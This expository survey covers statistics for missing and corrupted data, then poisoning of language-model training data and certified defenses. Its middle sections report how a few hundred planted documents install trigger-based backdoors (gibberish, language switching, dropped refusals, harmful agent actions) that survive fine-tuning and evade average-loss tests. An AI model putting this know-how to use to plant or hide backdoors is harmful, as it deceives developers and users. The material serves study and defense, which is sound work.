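Conformal prediction gives a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability, and it needs very few assumptions. For a probability of 90 percent, the user sets aside some records, measures how far the model's predictions are from their outcomes, and finds the distance that 90 percent of these errors stay within, with a small correction for the sample size. The range for a new record is the model's prediction plus or minus that distance. It contains the outcome with a probability of at least 90 percent if the new record comes from the same distribution as the ones set aside. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model gives wide ranges.

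This guarantee still holds when input values are missing. Margaux Zaffran and colleagues proved in 2023 that filling the gaps before applying the method preserves the guaranteed coverage on average over all records. Coverage can still be poor for incomplete records. For example, if 80 percent of records are complete, intervals that are right 95 percent of the time for those records and only 70 percent of the time for the rest give 90 percent coverage overall.

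Missing outcomes cause more trouble, because the user can measure errors only where the outcome is known. In the survey with two age groups, older people would supply only 250 of the 700 known errors, although they are half of the population. If their incomes are harder to predict, the intervals will be too narrow. The classic correction weights each answer by one over the probability of answering, which is 1/0.9 for a younger person and 1/0.5 for an older one.

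These probabilities usually have to be estimated, and a wrong model for them gives wrong weights. *Conformal Inference for Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the user supply several models of who answers and several models of the missing outcomes. The method chooses weights that make the known records match the whole sample under all of these models. If any one of the models is correct and outcomes are missing at random, the coverage approaches the target level as the sample grows. With missing outcomes, the guarantee is therefore weaker than that of ordinary conformal prediction, which holds at every sample size.

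### Two truths behind the same records

In the first survey, people left the question blank because of their income, so the values are missing not at random. The table compares the true population with a different population that would produce the same records.

| | True population | Alternative population |
|---|---|---|
| People who earn $30,000 | 800, of whom 90% answer | 900, of whom 80% answer |
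| People who earn $130,000 | 200, of whom 40% answer | 100, of whom 80% answer |
| Survey records | 720 low, 80 high, 200 blank | 720 low, 80 high, 200 blank |
| Average income | $50,000 | $40,000 |

No method can distinguish the two populations using the survey alone, at any sample size. Statisticians say that the average is not identifiable. In the alternative population the gaps are completely random, so the records also cannot show whether values are missing at random.

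A common check on imputation methods does not detect the problem. The analyst hides some recorded values, fills them in and compares the results with the truth. Some models are also trained by predicting hidden values, including *Marformer* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a neural network that predicts a probability distribution for each missing value. In the survey, such a model would learn that 10 percent of hidden incomes are high, and it would pass the check. But of the 200 people who left the question blank, 120, or 60 percent, are high earners. Singh and colleagues justify their training method only for values missing completely at random.

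### Assumptions that restore the answer

Further assumptions about how values go missing can make the truth identifiable again. One such assumption, no self-censoring, allows the chance that a value is missing to depend on all the other variables, even ones that are also missing, but not on the missing value itself. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (Xie, Xue and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a spinal tap for suspected Alzheimer's disease, which doctors order because of earlier results and the patient's wishes, not because of a result that nobody has seen yet.

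With two variables, such as income and savings, the argument takes only a few steps. Suppose that whether people state their income depends only on their savings, that whether they state their savings depends only on their income, and that one decision does not otherwise affect the other. Among people who state their savings, the analyst can measure how often those with savings s also state their income. By assumption this frequency, a(s), is the same for people who hide their savings. The analyst can measure the corresponding frequency b(i) for people with income i in the same way. A person with savings s and income i then gives a complete record with probability

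a(s) × b(i).

If a(s) is 50 percent and b(i) is 80 percent, the product is 40 percent, so each complete record of this kind stands for 2.5 people. Weighting every complete record this way recovers the full distribution, as long as every kind of person has some chance of giving a complete record. Wendland and colleagues also prove PAC guarantees for learning the probabilities of gaps that have this structure.

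Xie and colleagues add a hidden factor, such as a general reluctance to answer, that can affect whether several answers are missing at once. They state that the distribution remains identifiable, but their conditions look too weak to guarantee this. With two yes-or-no questions, the model without the hidden factor has seven unknown probabilities, and the records determine eight. Adding the factor raises the number of unknowns to eleven, so different populations can again produce the same records.

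None of these assumptions helps with the income survey, where people withhold their income because of how much they earn. The analyst would need outside information, such as tax records for some of the people who did not respond.

### Bounds without assumptions about the gaps

The economist Charles Manski proposed a different approach around 1990, which is to report every answer that the data allow. Let p be the share of people who answered and ȳ their average, and suppose that every value lies between L and U. The missing values average at least L and at most U, so

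pȳ + (1 − p)L ≤ true average ≤ pȳ + (1 − p)U.

In the survey, p is 0.8, ȳ is $40,000, L is $30,000 and U is $130,000. The true average is therefore between $32,000 + $6,000 = $38,000 and $32,000 + $26,000 = $58,000. The width of this range, (1 − p)(U − L), does not shrink as the survey grows, but the range contains the true average no matter why people skipped the question.

Weak assumptions narrow the range of possible averages. If higher earners are no more likely to answer than lower earners, at least 10 percent of people earn $130,000, and the average is at least $40,000. If lower earners are at most three times as likely to answer as higher earners, at most 25 percent of people earn $130,000, and the average is at most $55,000. Readers can judge each assumption separately and see how it changes the range.

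If incomes have no known maximum, the average has no upper bound. The median still has one, for the same reason that it withstands false sensor readings. Whatever the 200 people with blanks earn, 720 of the 1,000 people earn $30,000, so the median must be $30,000.

### Records that never enter the dataset

A blank shows that someone did not answer, but often whole records are missing and the analyst does not know how many. Manski's bounds cannot then be computed, because they require p. If an adversary deletes the records, the theory assumes a limit η on the share deleted, which takes the place of p.

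Statisticians call a sample truncated if it contains only the values that fall in some set S. Suppose machine temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 degrees and a standard deviation of 10, and the logger saves only readings above 70. The saved readings average about 78 degrees with a standard deviation of about 6, and collecting more readings would not bring these figures closer to the true values.

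If the analyst knows the rule and the data really follow a bell curve, the original mean and standard deviation can be recovered. A bell curve with density g produces a saved reading x with density

g(x) / Pr_g(S),

where Pr_g(S) is the probability that the curve gives to the set S. The analyst looks for the curve that makes the saved readings most likely. In practice, an algorithm starts with a guess, simulates readings from it, discards those outside S and compares the rest with the real data. If the simulated readings are too hot on average, it shifts the guess toward cooler temperatures. It adjusts the spread by comparing the averages of the squared readings.

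Constantinos Daskalakis, Themis Gouleakis, Christos Tzamos and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2018 that this works efficiently for bell curves in any number of dimensions d. With suitable parameters the problem is convex, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a wrong solution. If S has at least a constant probability, the algorithm needs about d²/ε² saved records, up to logarithmic factors, to recover the mean and the covariance matrix to within ε. S can have any shape, as long as the algorithm can check whether a given point belongs to it. Unlike most bounds for corrupted data, this one has no remaining error f(η), so enough records bring the estimate as close to the truth as the user likes.

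They also proved that no useful estimate is possible in general if S is unknown, because a complicated enough set can make one bell curve look like another. Suppose the true mean is 70 degrees and the logger drops readings according to their last decimal places, in a pattern that keeps about 37 percent of the possible values near 60 degrees, 22 percent near 70 and 14 percent near 80. The saved readings then look almost exactly like a full sample from a bell curve with a mean of 65. For any sample size, the pattern can be too fine to detect from the sample.

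This cannot happen when the set is simple. In 2019 Vasilis Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis gave an algorithm that works for unknown sets, including all convex sets. It needs more records as the set's boundary becomes more complex. An unknown cut-off temperature is harmless, for example, because the lowest saved reading is close to it.

Both algorithms depend heavily on the assumption that temperatures follow a bell curve. The analyst sees no readings below 70 degrees, so everything the estimate implies about cooler machines comes from the assumed shape. If the factory also had a group of idle machines at 20 degrees, the saved readings would be the same, and the estimated mean would be wrong by an amount that no test on those readings could reveal.

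## How do large language models behave when some of their training text is corrupt?

Large language models learn from trillions of words, mostly from the web. This text contains mistakes, duplicated pages, strings of random characters and perhaps documents that someone planted, and nobody knows how much of each. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, curated collections, for example to make it answer questions and refuse harmful requests.

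Proofs cover very little of this process. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, approaches the lowest possible error as computing power grows. In the later phase of training, halving the gap to that minimum takes about 128 times as much computing power. The proof assumes that training barely moves the network's parameters from their starting values and that errors in the training data average to zero, which is not true of planted text.

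Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments that compare models trained on clean text with similar models trained on corrupt text. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token), measured in nats. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always spread its probability equally over 20 tokens, including the actual next one, would have a perplexity of 20.

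### What lower average quality costs

The formula of Subramanyam and colleagues for predicting a model's loss is

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and Q the quality of the data, which in their experiments is the share of intact documents, or 1 − η. The remaining letters are constants to fit. With Q = 1 the formula reduces to the "Chinchilla" law of 2022, which relates loss to model size and dataset size.

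They tested the formula on two tasks. For plain text, they trained a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text. They corrupted between 0 and 50 percent of the documents by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. For English-to-German translation, they trained a model with 133 million parameters and blanked out half of the tokens in the corrupted samples. Each task took 63 runs, with three repetitions for every combination of three dataset sizes and seven quality levels.

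| Task | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 |

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that models are more robust to corruption than theory suggests, because the effective amount of data falls more slowly than its quality. But how fast it falls depends on γ/β (last column), not on γ alone: D^β Q^γ equals (D·Q^(γ/β))^β, so the effective amount of data is D·Q^(γ/β). For translation, corrupting half of the samples has the same effect as deleting 38 percent of them, so their conclusion holds. But for plain text, it has the same effect as deleting half of the documents, even though half of the tokens in each corrupted document are still correct.

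The formula also implies that corruption only slows learning. As D grows, the middle term vanishes for any fixed Q, so enough corrupt text would be as good as clean text. In the PAC guarantees, this would correspond to f(η) being zero, as it is for randomly flipped labels. The measured losses for plain text cast some doubt on this. The table gives their averages over the three repetitions.

| Training tokens | Loss, clean text | Loss, half of the documents corrupted | Increase | Increase according to the fitted formula |
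|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

With 10 billion tokens, corruption did nearly twice as much harm as the formula predicts. Some of the harm may be permanent, because a model trained on random tokens learns to expect them, or the model may have been too small to learn both the language and the noise. Three dataset sizes are too few to decide between these explanations. The experiments also used only one model size per task, so they did not test how the effect of corruption changes with model size.

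### A power law in the share of poison

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how the harm depends on the share η of poisoned tokens. They trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on 9 to 40 billion tokens and inserted either gibberish or unexpected passages of French. They compared each model with a clean one of the same size after the same amount of training. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

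perplexity(η)/perplexity(0) − 1 ≈ C·η^a,

with an exponent a that was not a whole number.

This is surprising because smooth models should give an exponent of 2. Suppose a learner estimates a temperature by averaging readings. The true mean is 20 degrees, but a share η of the readings are false and equal 30. The estimate moves by 10η, so its squared error is 100η². Doubling η from 1 to 2 percent quadruples this error, from 0.01 to 0.04.

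The proof by Halder and colleagues generalizes this example. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimize the clean loss. Poison adds a slope ηg to the loss at θ₀, where g is the slope of the loss on the poisoned text. If H is the curvature of the clean training loss, the minimum moves by about −ηH⁻¹g. The clean test loss is flat at θ₀, so a small move has no first-order effect. With G as the curvature of the test loss, the increase is

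½η² · gᵀH⁻¹GH⁻¹g,

plus terms of order η³. The proof requires the losses to be smooth functions without jumps or kinks of any order, the clean loss to curve upward in every direction, and training to reach the minimum. An exponent other than 2 means that at least one of these conditions fails, or that the coefficient of η² happens to be zero.

The exponent a strongly affects how much harm a small amount of poison does. If a developer removes 99 percent of the poison, the harm falls by a factor of 10,000 when a is 2, 100 when a is 1, and 10 when a is one half.

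Halder and colleagues suggest that fractional exponents come from heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner can limit the influence of any one example to some cap τ. A low cap discards information from the clean extremes, and a high one lets the poison do more harm. If the lost information is of order τ^(−β) and the poison's influence is of order ητ^γ (these exponents are unrelated to those in the data-quality formula), the two are equal at τ = η^(−1/(β+γ)). The resulting error is of order η^(β/(β+γ)), and since the loss grows with the square of the error,

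a = 2β/(β + γ).

The same trade-off explains the error rates for robust averages. With bounded variance, β and γ are both 1, so the error rate is √η and a = 1. With bounded fourth moments, β rises to 3, so the error rate is η^(3/4) and a = 1.5.

They also solved a regression model exactly and found that the exponent a depends on the amount of data per parameter. For one type of heavy-tailed data, a is 1 if every parameter has ample data and 1/2 if the number of records grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. When data is ample, the poisoned records shift every parameter slightly. When it is not, a parameter has so few clean records that a single poisoned one can make it badly wrong, and this happens to a small share of the parameters.

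The connection to language models is more speculative. Models learn strong patterns quickly and weak ones slowly, so Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a certain time acts like a cap. In support, they measure the curvature in one model with 168 million parameters and find that it looks heavy-tailed, but the argument also needs assumptions that they leave for future work. There are simpler ways to get an exponent below 2. In a training run of fixed length, for instance, poison displaces clean text, and losing that text does harm in proportion to η. The sum of a term in η and a term in η² looks like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2 over a limited range. Halder and colleagues consider a linear term that arises when training stops early, and conclude that it can't explain the results for their larger models.

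The exponent a is too unstable for forecasts. It drifted during training, and by the end both a and C were larger for larger models. Suppose 1 percent poison raises perplexity by 5 percent in a test. At 0.01 percent poison, the law predicts an increase of 0.05 percent if a is 1 and 0.005 percent if a is 1.5. A developer who measures a on a small model could therefore misjudge the effect on a large one by a factor of ten. The law may also change at very low values of η, where Halder and colleagues call for more experiments.

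### When training breaks down

Smooth laws describe training runs that succeed, but noise can also make a run diverge, meaning that the loss rises and does not recover. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on clean text with random tokens mixed in. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged.

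The form of the noise mattered as much as its amount. Random tokens did the most damage when they came from a set of five, and less when they came from the full vocabulary of 200,000. This may explain why an earlier study, which drew its noise from the full vocabulary, found only modest increases in loss and no divergence. Noise on the web often resembles the more harmful small-set kind, since strings such as hash codes use few different characters. Whether the five tokens were common or rare made no difference, but inserting them between the original tokens was worse than overwriting the originals.

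Adding layers sharply raised the rate at which training diverged, while widening a ten-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters changed it little. With only 5 percent noise, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of 20 runs (15 percent), so the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 38 percent. In a PAC guarantee, these failures would count toward δ, the probability that training fails altogether. A formula for the average loss does not include this probability.

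Zhang and colleagues also found a warning sign of divergence in the scores that determine how much each token in a transformer draws on earlier ones. After 1,000 steps, the largest score exceeded about 1,800 in settings where noise caused divergence. It exceeded about 4,000 when the cause was too high a learning rate, so engineers can tell the two causes apart. In a model with 540 million parameters, normalizing the vectors used to compute these scores prevented every divergence, even with 70 percent noise, where all 20 runs had failed without normalization. Cleaning the data was still better, because noise made even the models that did not diverge worse at predicting clean text.

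### A fixed number of poisoned documents

An attacker usually wants to cause a particular behavior rather than raise the average loss. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that this requires controlling a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

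Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. Into each dataset they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded random tokens. They wanted to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, and ran every setting three times, which produced 72 models.

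With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. The perplexity of the generated text rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The number of documents needed is only approximately constant across model sizes. A chart published by Anthropic, one of the organizations behind the study, shows that with 250 documents the backdoor appeared latest and was weakest in the smallest model. With 500, the curves for all four sizes nearly coincide.

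It makes sense that more clean text does not dilute the poison. Suppose that a phrase occurs in 250 poisoned documents and 10 clean ones. Gibberish follows the phrase in 96 percent of the documents that contain it, whether the whole dataset has a million documents or a billion. Only clean documents containing the phrase would change that percentage, and an attacker can choose a phrase that hardly anyone uses. This explains why the link between the phrase and gibberish stays strong in the data, but not how many examples a network needs to learn it. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any weakening of the attack by the additional clean text.

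Other experiments in the study gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, and hardly at all on their share of the data. Packing many poisoned samples into the same training step made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behavior takes a certain number of separate updates. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to stop refusing requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed was about the same with 1,000 clean examples as with 100,000.

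The results of Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, also fit the pattern, though they studied a different behavior. They planted text that favored one of two competing companies or brands, then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to statements favoring that name than to the same statements with the names swapped. They report poison as a share of the training tokens, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from that share and the model's size. The table pairs models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens.

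| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Share of training tokens | Shift in preference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |

The share of poisoned tokens differs by a factor of ten within each pair, but the shifts are similar in two of the three pairs. The number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than their share does.

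### What survives later training

Models are fine-tuned before users see them, and this might remove the effects of the poison. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it removes their gibberish backdoor. When they continued pretraining the language-switching model on clean text, its backdoor gradually weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to find a general rule.

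In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the shift in preference, especially in larger models. With 0.1 percent poison, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest. Each figure comes from 20 test comparisons for each of three pairs of names, so a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from none.

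In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned to plant a harmful action in response to a trigger. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. After this training, the smallest model still took the harmful action at least once in 32 attempts on 13 percent of the test prompts, the middle one on 52 percent and the largest on 93 percent. With a different kind of trigger, the figures were 2, 4 and 10.5 percent.

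A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts works, which can make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. If each attempt had an 8 percent chance of working, 93 percent of prompts would count as successes. The measure is still relevant because an agent that runs many times a day gives an attacker many attempts. When the poison made up only 0.0005 percent of the data, or 2,500 documents, the largest model still took the action on 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run. Models trained without poison never took the action.

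Neither trend with size can safely be extended to larger models. The two studies planted different behaviors, measured them differently and used different fine-tuning. They may disagree because clean fine-tuning repeatedly trains a model's ordinary answers, such as comparisons between brands, but never includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the response to the trigger. Neither study varied these factors separately.

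The largest model in these poisoning experiments has 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far larger. The planted behaviors were also simple: gibberish, a change of language, a dropped refusal, a preference or one fixed action. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or more complex behaviors, and notes that earlier work found it harder to plant flawed code or bypass safety training than to cause gibberish. The experiments used open models or models that the researchers trained themselves, except for one commercial model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned through its public interface. They did not test commercial developers' private filtering and fine-tuning, which might or might not remove more of the poison.

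### Why a good average allows a backdoor

A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, although such a small share of the text has almost no effect on the average loss. These findings are consistent because the average hardly depends on inputs that are rare in the test data. Let p be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, e₁ the error rate on them and e₀ the error rate on all others. The overall error is

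(1 − p)e₀ + p·e₁.

If a guarantee limits the overall error rate to b, it implies only that e₁, the error rate on inputs containing the trigger, is at most b/p, where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it. If b is 1 percent and one input in a million contains the trigger, b/p is 10,000, which doesn't restrict e₁ because an error rate can't exceed 1. To limit e₁ to 10 percent, the guarantee would have to limit the overall error rate to one in ten million.

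The best guarantee for a deterministic rule under strong contamination is an error of at most 2η. With η at 0.00016 percent, this is 3.2 errors per million inputs, far better than anyone can prove for a language model. But if the trigger appears in one input per million, the model could still be wrong on every input that contains it and stay well within the limit.

A rarely triggered backdoor also has little effect on the average test loss. After the trigger, a model with the gibberish backdoor gives each of about 200,000 tokens a similar probability, so its loss on normal text is about 12 nats per token. If its usual loss is 3 nats and one test token in a million follows a trigger, the backdoor raises the average loss by 0.000009 nats. In the experiments by Subramanyam and colleagues, repeated clean runs on 10 billion tokens differed by up to 0.003 nats, over 300 times the backdoor's effect.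 Standard benchmarks are no more sensitive. The largest poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5 percent on tests of general ability after pretraining, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

A larger test set helps only if it contains the trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a tester needs about three million random inputs for a 95 percent chance of including it, and a phrase that nobody uses will not appear at all. But an attacker who can send text to the finished model can use the trigger as often as they like, so its rarity in ordinary use does not limit the harm. Ruling out this kind of attack requires a separate bound on each prediction, which certified defenses, including some for text generation, try to provide.

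## Can a single prediction be certified against poisoned data?

A certificate applies to a single prediction, not to a model's overall error. It is a number k, computed for that prediction, such that changing up to k training examples in any way would not change the model's answer. This holds even if an adversary knows the input in advance and chooses all k changes to alter that one answer.

A certificate is useful even if the training data already contain poison. If at most k examples are planted, removing them is one of the changes that the certificate covers, so a model trained on the clean data would give the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that it would not change. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) defines as the share of test inputs whose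 predictions are both correct and certified for a given limit on changes.

### Why knowing the target helps the adversary

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, derived the lowest possible error when the adversary sees the test input before altering a share η of the training data. If the original labels are free of noise and the class of rules has VC dimension d, this error is of order dη. An adversary who does not know the input can raise a deterministic rule's error only to 2η.

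For example, a factory might have 100,000 records covering 201 types of machine, where the status of one type does not help predict that of another. One type makes up 90 percent of the machines, and each of the other 200 makes up 0.05 percent, or about 50 records. An adversary who can alter 100 records (η = 0.1 percent) can relabel about two rare types, which causes errors on 0.1 percent of machines. But an adversary who knows which machine the learner will be tested on can relabel whichever rare type that machine belongs to. A learner that follows the labels is then wrong about all the rare types, which together make up 10 percent of the machines, and one that ignores the labels and guesses is wrong about half of them. No learner can therefore guarantee an error below about 5 percent. A richer class can contain more independent facts of this kind, which is why the error grows with d.

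Hanneke and colleagues achieve an error of order dη by splitting the n records into about 7ηn parts, training a sub-model on each and taking a majority vote. In the example this gives 700 parts of about 143 records each. The adversary can alter records in at most about a seventh of the parts, so if fewer than a sixth of the sub-models would err on clean data, fewer than a third err after the attack and the vote is still right. The probability that a sixth or more would err on clean data is at most six times their average error. With the one-inclusion graph algorithm this average is at most 7dη, which makes the final bound 42dη. Larsen and colleagues showed that this algorithm can fail when an adversary adds inputs to its training set, but most of the parts contain no altered records. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to reduce the constant of 42, which is large enough that at η = 0.1 percent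 the bound exceeds 1 once d reaches 24.

### Why some learners have to be random

If no rule in the class is perfect, an adversary who knows the test input can defeat any deterministic learner. Suppose a learner has 10,000 records of identical machines, each faulty with probability one half, so no rule can have an error below 50 percent. The number of "faulty" labels varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so an adversary who may alter 100 labels can nearly always choose which label is in the majority. An adversary who also knows the status of the next machine can make a majority vote wrong about 98 percent of the time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has cases like this, in which its error is at least twice that of the best rule.

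*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a randomized learner can keep the excess error to order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better. In the example, the learner can draw about 100 of the 10,000 records at random and predict their majority label. On average, the adversary has altered only one of these records, and one label seldom decides a vote among 100, so the adversary can raise the error only from 50 to about 58 percent.

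For a class of m rules, the learner picks a rule at random with probability proportional to

exp(−t × the rule's mistake rate on the sample), where t = √(ln m/η).

Accurate rules are the most likely choice, but altering a few records barely changes each rule's probability. For infinite classes of rules, the learner first uses a small random part of the sample to find a finite set that represents the class well enough.

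The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the learner's random choices. The learner can draw a random number r between 0 and 1 and predict "faulty" if r is below the probability the learner gives to that answer. The adversary can shift this probability only slightly, so knowing r helps the adversary only if r lies in the narrow range between the old and new probabilities. Like the bound for noise-free labels, this one has large constants. The proven bound on the excess error is 36√(dη) · ln(e/(dη)), which is below 1 only if dη is less than about four in a million.

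### Deep partition aggregation

Splitting the data and voting is also the most common way to compute certificates for neural networks. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed the following method:

1. Assign every training example to one of several partitions by a fixed calculation on the example itself. For an image, this can be the sum of its pixel values, divided by the number of partitions, with the remainder as the partition's number.
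2. Train a separate sub-model on each partition, with a fixed order of examples and fixed random seeds, so that the same partition always produces the same sub-model.
3. Let all the sub-models classify the new input and output the class with the most votes.
4. Compute the certificate from the gap between the top class and the others.

Each example is assigned to a partition independently of the others, so inserting or deleting one changes a single partition and at most one vote. Suppose 250 sub-models give 160 votes to "cat", 70 to "dog" and 20 to other classes. In the worst case, each change moves a vote from "cat" to "dog" and narrows the gap by two. After 44 changes, "cat" still leads by 116 to 114. The 45th can produce a tie at 115, so the prediction is certified against 44 changes, or 45 if the fixed tie-breaking rule favors "cat".

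Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different partition. The 44 changes therefore cover only 22 altered examples.

The same calculation protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the trigger does not already fool a model trained on clean data. The user computes the certificate for the input as it arrives, including any trigger, so it does not matter how rare the trigger is in ordinary use.

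The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The last column gives the largest budget at which certified accuracy is at least 50 percent.

| Dataset | What the adversary may change | Sub-models | Accuracy without an attack | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Whole examples | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
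| MNIST | Whole examples | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole examples | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole examples | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | Whole examples | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| MNIST | Labels only | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

More sub-models allow a larger gap in votes, but each one trains on less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 sub-models lowers both the accuracy and the certificate. With 50, accuracy is 70 percent, while ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 images exceed 95 percent. Nine changes are 0.018 percent of the training set.

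Certificates are much larger when the adversary can change only labels. Because the images are trustworthy in that case, the learner can use all of them, without labels, to learn a common set of features. Each sub-model then needs only a few labels to connect these features to classes.

Training takes a manageable amount of time. The 50 sub-models for CIFAR-10 took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and 1,000 smaller ones took about five hours. The more lasting burden is that every prediction requires running all the sub-models.

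### Larger certificates from the same data

The calculation above assumes that every change takes a vote from the leading class and gives it to the runner-up. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) make the calculation less pessimistic by splitting the data into smaller parts and giving each part to several sub-models in a fixed pattern. With 1,000 sub-models instead of 250, each part might go to four of them, so each sub-model is still trained on 1/250 of the data.

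One poisoned example can then affect four votes out of 1,000, the same share as before. But if one of those four sub-models already votes for "dog", the attacker gains nothing from it, so the gap shrinks by at most six votes instead of eight. The certificate adds up the largest such losses over the parts the attacker might attack. On CIFAR-10, partition aggregation has a certified accuracy of more than 46 percent for 10 changes and about 34 percent for 20. Finite aggregation raises certified accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points without lowering ordinary accuracy, but it requires several times as many sub-models.

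*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that one wrong label is enough to change a sub-model's vote. Suppose ten sub-models vote 8 to 2 and the leading class loses ties. An attacker has to move three votes, so the standard certificate covers only two label changes. But if every sub-model needs at least 30 wrong labels to change its vote, the attacker needs at least 90, and the certificate rises to 89. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a polynomial-time algorithm to find the combination of votes that an attacker could move with the fewest wrong labels to change the prediction.

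On CIFAR-10, the paper's method with ten sub-models certified up to 26.5 percent more label changes for the median test image than the standard method with 1,000. The main results are for infinitely wide networks, whose training is mathematically equivalent to a simpler method that allows an exact count of the wrong labels needed to change a prediction. The results cover only label changes, so they do not improve on the table's figure of nine arbitrary changes.

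### How much poison any defense could tolerate

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, also by Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to predict an input accurately, no defense with N training examples can tolerate more than order N/n poisoned ones. Beyond that limit, a random set of n examples will usually contain at least one poisoned example. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several idealized problems, including one where the learner can only memorize each input's label.

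If the conjecture holds, partition aggregation is optimal up to a constant factor. It can train N/n accurate sub-models on n examples each, and an attacker has to poison a constant fraction of them. A stronger defense would then require a learner that needs fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving the sub-models altered copies of their training images, a standard way to learn more from few examples. This doubled the certified budgets on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on GTSRB without reducing accuracy.

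However, the conjecture looks too strong for noisy labels. If 51 percent of the labels for an input are correct, a learner needs about 4,100 of them for a 90 percent chance that the majority is right. With a million labels, N/n is about 240, but a majority vote over all of them has an expected lead of 20,000, so it can withstand almost 10,000 corrupted labels. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the share of correct labels approaches one half, so no constant factor can account for it.

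### Certificates from randomness

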